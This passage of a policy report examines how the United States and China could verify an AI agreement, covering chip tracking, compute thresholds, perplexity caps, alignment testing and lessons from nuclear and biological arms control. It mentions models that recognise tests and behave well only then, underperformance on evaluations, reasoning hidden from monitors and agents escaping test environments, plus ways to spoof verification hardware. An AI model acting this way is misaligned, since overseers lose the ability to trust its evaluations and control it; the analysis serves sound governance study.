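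| National intelligence | Communications, purchases, power use | Far more than a treaty requires | Conceal the project | Works today, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. They would visit each declared data centre, record its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would focus on chips and their supply chain rather than search for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory.

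Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that returns within four milliseconds comes from no more than 400 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the answer to make a chip seem more distant, but cannot make the answer arrive faster than light allows. Several servers can therefore place a chip in a region without revealing the building. The weak point is that anyone who extracts the key can install it in a decoy at the declared site and move the real chip elsewhere.

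Outsiders can already estimate the size of some large sites. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such estimates help to find a missing data centre but do not show what its chips are doing. Monitoring only the best-known developers would also miss much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that the leading developers together probably use less than half of it, though it expects their share to grow.

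### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can ask its operator to account for how the chips were used. The operator keeps a log of every job, and inspectors repeat a random sample of jobs to see whether they get the logged results. Power meters help inspectors check whether the log covers all the work the chips did. If too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

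Repeating a job requires its code and data, which the developer wants to protect. Baker and colleagues would therefore repeat it in a small data centre guarded by both governments, so that only the verdict leaves the building. Washington and Beijing would find this hard to set up, because each would suspect the other of hiding a transmitter in the equipment. Researchers also have to learn how to detect data that a cheat has designed to pass the test, and how to predict how much power an honestly reported job should use.

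Other devices would sit beside the chips. A network tap copies the data passing between them and checks it against the declared work. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that can save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Features inside the chips might eventually leave the smallest margin for error, according to Baker and colleagues, but each country would have to trust the chip's maker. China already worries about backdoors in American chips, and the United States would be unlikely to rely on a certificate from a Huawei chip.

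The least intrusive idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to users but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. A link that can carry 100,000 fragments of text a second, at 4 bytes each, moves 400 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending a single full update of about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters would take almost six days, and a training run involves many thousands of updates.

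A developer that compressed its updates a hundredfold would cut the six days to less than an hour and a half, so inspectors would have to keep reviewing the limit. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and receives rewards, is another difficulty because much of the computing goes into writing answers. From outside, that looks like ordinary service to customers.

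### What staff could reveal

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of 200 staff independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for a staff of 20. As AI takes over more of the research, governments will need fewer people to run a secret project, so these methods will become less effective while the models become more dangerous.

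Baker and colleagues expect the layers to reinforce each other. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the three that depend on people would have a 66 percent chance of catching it, and all six would have an 88 percent chance. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and it might use the names of those who came forward to punish them. The calculation is still a good reason to build the hardware, since the layers available today depend so heavily on people's courage.

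### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Most proposals for limiting AI development set a compute threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations for one training run, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. A run at the threshold takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

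Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of six each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate such gains by comparing the abilities of successive models with the compute used to train them. The table uses the chip price from MIRI's draft treaty and covers the case of a developer who hides the run inside a legitimate data centre with 100,000 chips.

| When | Operations for the same result | Chips for 100 days | Price of the chips | Share of the site's chip time | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
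| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $900 million | 29% | 9 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | $150 million | 4.8% | 61 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | $25 million | 0.8% | About 370 |

Within a year, a developer could legally build the model that the threshold was supposed to stop. After two years, the developer would need only slightly more chips than the 760 or so that America's November rule lets an overseas data centre provide to a Chinese company without a licence. Each time negotiators lowered the threshold to keep up, more ordinary companies would come under inspection. The checks would also become more intrusive. Inspectors can manage 370 samples if every check works, but the developer has to expose about forty times as much code and data as it did for nine samples.

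The calculation may overstate how easily a small secret project could keep up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one of his invented examples, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. A project with 800 chips might therefore miss some of the gains. If efficiency tripled each year, the slower rate that MIRI's draft assumes, the run would still need about 3,200 chips after two years.

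Anthropic has since shown that the problem already exists. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He published the figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as part of a debate about how companies could slow down. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of his post, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

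California and New York both set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in their frontier AI laws. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on that figure alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors' models, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The proposal is therefore not an obvious attempt to burden rivals.

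The news alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that matching it with newer methods would still take about 10²⁶. If he is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ still covers the most dangerous models but is close to missing them. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10²⁴, which gives it a wider margin.

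Governments could instead limit all the compute a developer uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving compute alone slows progress to about 73 percent of its former speed. Developers would find it harder to get around this limit by using compute more efficiently, because the experiments that find better methods need chips too. If the limit covered every chip a company had, it would also be fairly easy to check, since inspectors would only need to count the chips. But governments will want companies to go on serving customers, and to separate that work from research, inspectors would again have to look at what the chips are doing.

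### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring a model's perplexity instead of measuring the machines. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. If the model typically gives the correct fragment a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called loss. A lower perplexity or loss means better prediction, and a model that predicts better is usually more capable in general.

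In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare these figures and use them in shared safety standards. Developers would keep to common limits like those Altman and Brockman proposed a week later. Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it between pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning. It also doesn't go out of date when developers find more efficient methods. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's results would show competitors where the company stands, but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify the disclosure.

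Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
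| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

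Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse than it is, by changing how training ends or training the model partly on a different task. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost a company almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Auditors would spot that trick, but to rule out subtler ones they might have to read the developer's training algorithms and data. Verifying the perplexity figure would then be very intrusive, even though the figure itself reveals few secrets.

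Kaplan would give more weight to what models can do after all their training. A company can lower its models' scores on such tests only by lying or by making its product worse. This is a good argument about companies with customers, but a secret government project loses nothing by hiding its abilities from inspectors. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

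Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores at the expense of what people want. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary, because the best-behaved model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which may have affected how it behaved. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

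Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap on perplexity as one part of a slowdown, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think developers would correct its faults over time. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, allowing a sudden jump if the cap ended or a thief passed the methods to a rival. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to building new models and how well people can monitor it.

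Comparing the two countries' models would add difficulties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that models divide text into fragments differently and learn from different data, which changes their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's published loss is 0.761 and Fable 5.2's is 0.237, but OpenAI and Anthropic measured them on different texts, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. American and Chinese officials would need a common set of texts in both languages and a way to score models that divide Chinese characters and English words differently.

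### Why alignment is harder to check than compute

Alignment is harder to inspect than chips, which can be counted, because it concerns what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried yet, including ones in which it has more power than it had during testing. Suppose inspectors run 3,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. At the usual 95 percent confidence, they can conclude only that it misbehaves in fewer than about one case in 1,000. If people then use it a million times a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily, and some failures would be unacceptable even once.

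Even that conclusion assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test, and more tests of the same kind would not help. A developer might also train its model on the tests, on purpose or by accident. Inspectors can confirm that a country kept the compute used to train a model below a set limit, or that the model passed a particular test, but Baker and colleagues warn that somebody still has to show that complying with these rules makes people safer.

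The result also depends on computing power, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that an agent solves harder tasks when testers let it use more. A government that wanted its model to look harmless could therefore test it with little computing power and truthfully report a low score. Shared evaluations would need an agreed computing budget as well as agreed questions, and officials would have to raise the budget as computing became cheaper.

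It is easier to check that the model tested is the one in use. A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and use another. To prevent this, inspectors could take a fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Some chips already have protected areas that can run code both sides have approved while hiding the model from the testers and the test questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government.

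With those protections, shared evaluations could show that a model has a dangerous ability, that it refuses certain requests under agreed conditions, or that a country released the same model it had tested. They could not show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or will stay under control. They would therefore help Washington and Beijing more in deciding when to issue a warning than in certifying that a rival's system is safe.

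Some researchers hope to study how bad behaviour arises as well as the behaviour itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make unwanted traits more common. Such measurements could provide better evidence of alignment than a test the model can recognise. But inspectors would need to see the training process, which is among developers' most closely guarded secrets.

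Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both countries trusted could carry out inspections and report only whether it found a violation. They also suggest training models to refuse to help break an international agreement. Both ideas could greatly reduce how much human inspectors have to see, but each side would have to know that the AI was behaving as intended. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make today's systems follow such rules, but that getting much more capable systems to do so may be as hard as alignment itself.

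### Trials in 2026 and the time still needed

The most informative trials of 2026 involved outside experts working inside American companies. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up research there. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to describe what kinds of evidence were missing and which conclusions depended on them.

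This arrangement protects the developer because only the inspector sees the evidence, but it works only for readers who trust the inspector's judgement. Many Americans will trust METR, but Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American group's judgement of an American company without seeing the evidence. They might accept a joint team with members from both countries, but its Chinese members would then learn what Anthropic had removed, which is again the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

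Anthropic plans to go further and host evaluators from several organisations, much as Amodei proposed in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They will monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Apollo Research has announced a similar pilot with OpenAI. Such trials can teach evaluators what to ask for and which evidence they can publish. But they are a weak test of treaty inspections, because both companies agreed to them, whereas a government might try to hide a weapons programme.

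Hardware will take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most of the other methods in their paper would need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programmes and organised attempts to break the devices.

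If the equipment took three years to reach data centres and the sixfold efficiency trend held, a developer could by then repeat today's run of 10²⁶ operations with about 130 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their system to monitor projects that use thousands of chips.

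## What nuclear and biological arms control shows

Governments have signed arms agreements with almost every degree of verification, from none to inspectors living beside a missile factory. Some agreements with little verification lasted for decades. The most ambitious plan failed within months, partly because neither side would give up its advantage first.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest. Once that system and punishments for violators were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge. No country could use its UN veto to escape punishment. Baruch warned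 that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. The international authority would come afterwards. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to force its plan on others.

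The Soviet position shifted slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that the country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would have belonged to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The US Department of Energy's *international control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

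A better sequence of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They find that the American government had lost hope by mid-1946.

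Baruch proposed moving in stages, which is the usual solution when neither side wants to go first. Suppose each government has to give up things worth 12. If one gives up everything first, it risks losing 12. If they alternate in twelve equal steps, neither ever risks losing more than 1. This works only for concessions that a government can divide and take back. The United States could not have taken back its knowledge of bomb-making after sharing it, and the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its uranium mines secret again after inspectors learned them.

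The same distinction applies to AI. Each government could switch off its chips a tenth at a time and restart them if the other cheated, but neither could take back a training method it had disclosed. A pause in stages is therefore more practical than disclosure in stages. China could also raise a milder form of Gromyko's objection, because MIRI's draft treaty would let American companies keep using models that are better than China's.

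### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup. Each promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. They used text instead of speech to reduce misunderstandings and give each side time to think.

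The hotline was useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. Soviet commanders watching those aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The incident channel of September 2026 has much the same purpose.

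The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 went further by setting rules. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It also required notice of exercises that might endanger shipping, but it did not limit the number of ships or where they could go.

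Dangerous encounters became rarer. The two navies also met every year to review incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But rules against accidents could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The United States and China signed an agreement in 1998 that was weaker than the US-Soviet one. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea but contained few rules. It did not prevent the collision near Hainan in 2001, and China suspended the meetings in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The US-Soviet agreement probably worked better because naval officers ran it and both navies expected to meet again the next day. A similar agreement on AI could forbid agents from entering hospital systems or nuclear command networks, and engineers from both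 countries could meet once a year to review breaches.

### The missile agreements of 1972

The day after they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons for the first time. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet launchers, and set separate ceilings for submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 defensive missiles at each, which they later reduced to one site. They limited defences because a country that could stop most incoming missiles would give its rival a reason to build more missiles.

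Neither agreement had inspectors. Each government used its own satellites to count launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. This was enough because a missile silo takes a long time to build and is easy to see from above. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Six years later the Soviet government admitted that the radar was a violation.

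Rough equality made the freeze acceptable. The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. A freeze in 1961, when the Soviet Union had about four long-range missiles ready, would have kept it far behind.

The freeze limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. A country could replace 1,000 single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying three warheads each, and go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement. Both sides took advantage of this, and their warhead totals kept rising. A limit on training compute has the same weakness, because developers can find ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against missiles from countries other than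 Russia.

### Inspectors on site

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors checked the initial numbers, watched the destruction and could visit listed sites at short notice. Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

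The complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single banned missile would prove a violation. They still had to distinguish banned missiles from legal ones. The Votkinsk factory continued to make a long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned type, so inspectors measured the containers that left the factory and later X-rayed some of them. They did not need to see how the missile's guidance system or warhead worked.

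Washington demanded intrusive inspections while expecting Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev proved willing, American officials reduced their demands because they did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants. American AI companies would probably be just as reluctant if Beijing accepted inspections, so negotiators should first ask what access both countries would grant.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001, but the treaty's ban on missiles had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and left the treaty in August 2019. Inspections of AI would need to last at least as long as the limits they check, and both would need to change as the technology improved.

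### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they had. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

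The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own programme. It employed tens of thousands of people on this work and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but knew little for certain until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

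Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after he visited former American weapons sites in 1991. The lack of inspections had therefore also hurt the United States, which had ended its weapons program but could not prove it.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that inspections would expose defence research and companies' trade secrets without catching determined cheats. They were partly right, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. If countries promised to keep AI under human control but didn't allow inspections of their systems, a country could likewise hide a large violation.

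### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, work like combination locks. American engineers developed them after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found lightly guarded American bombs on allied aircraft. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the devices in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar.

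Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared the principle and basic design of its warhead locks but kept the codes and the inner workings of its warheads secret. This was fairly easy while the locks were separate from the explosive parts. Engineers later built locks deep inside warheads so that a thief could not bypass them. Explaining a lock in full then required explaining the warhead too.

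Washington was much less willing to share the later locks. It reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with them in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it paid for fences, detectors and training to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons but did not supply its advanced locks. Lawyers worried that doing so would break the rules against helping other countries with nuclear weapons. Pakistan might have rejected the locks even if Washington had offered them, because Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

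The case shows that a government will sometimes give its main rival a safety idea in the middle of an arms race, since McNaughton spoke only two months after the Cuban crisis. It is weaker evidence that sharing the idea made anyone safer. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, but its leaders had always kept tight control of their generals and might have fitted them anyway.

For AI, the equivalents of the early locks are ideas that a developer can explain without describing its model, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of weights or having a separate system that can cut an agent's network access. Advanced alignment methods are more like the later locks because they are part of how developers train a model. Unlike locks, which did not make bombs more powerful, some of these methods also make the product more useful.

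American engineers also knew that their locks worked, but nobody can yet offer a rival a proven method for controlling an AI system more capable than its supervisors. Even a good safety device may encourage risk, as the locks did by making it easier to justify keeping thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Better alignment methods might likewise lead governments to put AI in charge of more things.

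### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation while trying to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine.

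Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called this "a good idea" but never formally replied. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This is restraint without a treaty, but neither side can send inspectors to confirm it.

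Trump wants a new nuclear treaty that includes China. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal ceiling near the American level would let China expand its arsenal to about eight times its current size, while a freeze would keep it far behind the other two countries.

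Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. They argue that China's rise makes treaties between Washington and Moscow alone inadequate. If Beijing follows the Soviet example and accepts limits only when it is closer to equality, a three-way treaty may be many years away. In AI, the best American and Chinese models are months apart, so China might see less reason to wait. But the gap in chips is much wider, so China might still put off a limit on compute, which would in effect limit chips.

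In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but took no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association also noted that Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do, but did not repeat China's position that Washington and Moscow must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

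One missing sentence is weak evidence. That same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 of his own. If his account is accurate, China still has terms, and they have become more specific. Chinese and American officials have also met quietly this year about American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing, so there is at least some contact to build on.

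The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment to start dialogues, with clear directives from the leaders, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The AI dialogue could easily fail to produce results too if officials have no specific task to finish.

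### How AI differs from weapons

Zaidi and Dafoe consider early nuclear technology one of the best historical comparisons for AI, but they list many differences. Biological weapons are closer to AI in some respects.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main developers | Governments | Governments | Private companies |
| Civilian value | Reactors are useful, bombs are not | The same laboratories make vaccines | The same model can do office work and break into computers |
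| Copying | Every bomb needs scarce material | A small sample can multiply | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Visibility of tests | Explosions shake the ground | Easy to hide | Looks like ordinary computing |
| Escape | A bomb cannot leave by itself | A pathogen can infect its makers and spread | Agents have already got out of test environments |

**Private developers.** The governments that signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement commanded the ships it covered, but Washington does not command OpenAI and would need laws requiring AI companies to comply with an agreement. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. A company can cover sensitive equipment or remove papers from view if it shows its compliance another way. Chemical companies helped negotiate these terms, and AI companies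 would probably have to do the same.

**Civilian value.** Medium-range missiles had no civilian use, so destroying them did little economic harm. A strict limit on AI would delay medicines and cost companies a lot of money. The two countries would also find it harder to agree on where to stop. With nuclear weapons, China can be fairly safe with far fewer warheads than the United States. If one warhead in ten survived a surprise attack, China would have about 60 left and the United States about 500, but 60 are enough to devastate any attacker. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, which makes rough equality, as in 1972, a less stable basis for an AI agreement.

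The inspection methods of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty might work for AI chips, which are scarce and bulky, but not for trained models. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching it burn, but watching a company delete a model would not tell them whether someone had kept a copy. Training a frontier model is more like making fuel for a bomb because it depends on those chips, while the trained model is more like a pathogen because it is easy to copy.

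In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could easily detect tests in the first three places. To check for underground tests, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The governments therefore banned only the tests they could already check for. The United States and China could likewise start with what they can check, such as very large data centres, which satellites can see. But underground testing continued for decades, and secret work on smaller AI systems could continue too.

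Unlike a bomb, an AI system might escape its developers' control. If it can, each country has a selfish reason to restrain itself, and a stronger reason than in most arms talks to help its rival avoid mistakes. However, the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk suggests that governments may hide accidents even when the danger is shared. Soviet officials hid the cause from their own citizens while people were dying, because the truth would have exposed the weapons programme. A government whose secret model escaped would also be tempted to hide it.

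The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement apply best to AI, because they depended on both sides wanting to avoid an accidental war and not on the nature of the weapons. The early locks are a good model for sharing simple safety measures. The satellite counts of 1972 and the inspections of 1987 offer useful methods for controlling chips and data centres, if governments revise the limits as AI becomes more efficient. These methods offer little help in controlling a model once it exists. The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention is more relevant to AI than to nuclear weapons, because dangerous work can look ordinary in both AI and biology.

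### An atomic agency and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

Several proposals would copy nuclear institutions instead of individual treaties. The most detailed is Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared online in July 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries do not divert it to weapons. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Under it, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

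Belfield would begin with national rules. Developers would tell their governments about large training runs in advance, assess the risks and let outsiders test the results. An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent, monitor developers and share the benefits of AI. It would start by comparing companies' published policies with what they do, and only later send auditors into data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by denying advanced chips to any country without rules that the agency had certified.

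The fourth part of the plan is a US-led project in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together. Agreements with adversaries come last in its timetable. Such a project might be safer than several competing ones, but Beijing would see its main rivals pooling their chips and talent.

Belfield answers the objection that software is too intangible for such an agency by pointing to the machines needed to make it. Each kind of specialised nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. This is a strong reply for training, but it helps less with a model that someone has already stolen or released.

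The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing much more compute. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, and acknowledged that better algorithms would make the plan less attractive. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations therefore weakens the case for the plan, because an agency that watched only the largest runs would miss some of the models it was meant to control.

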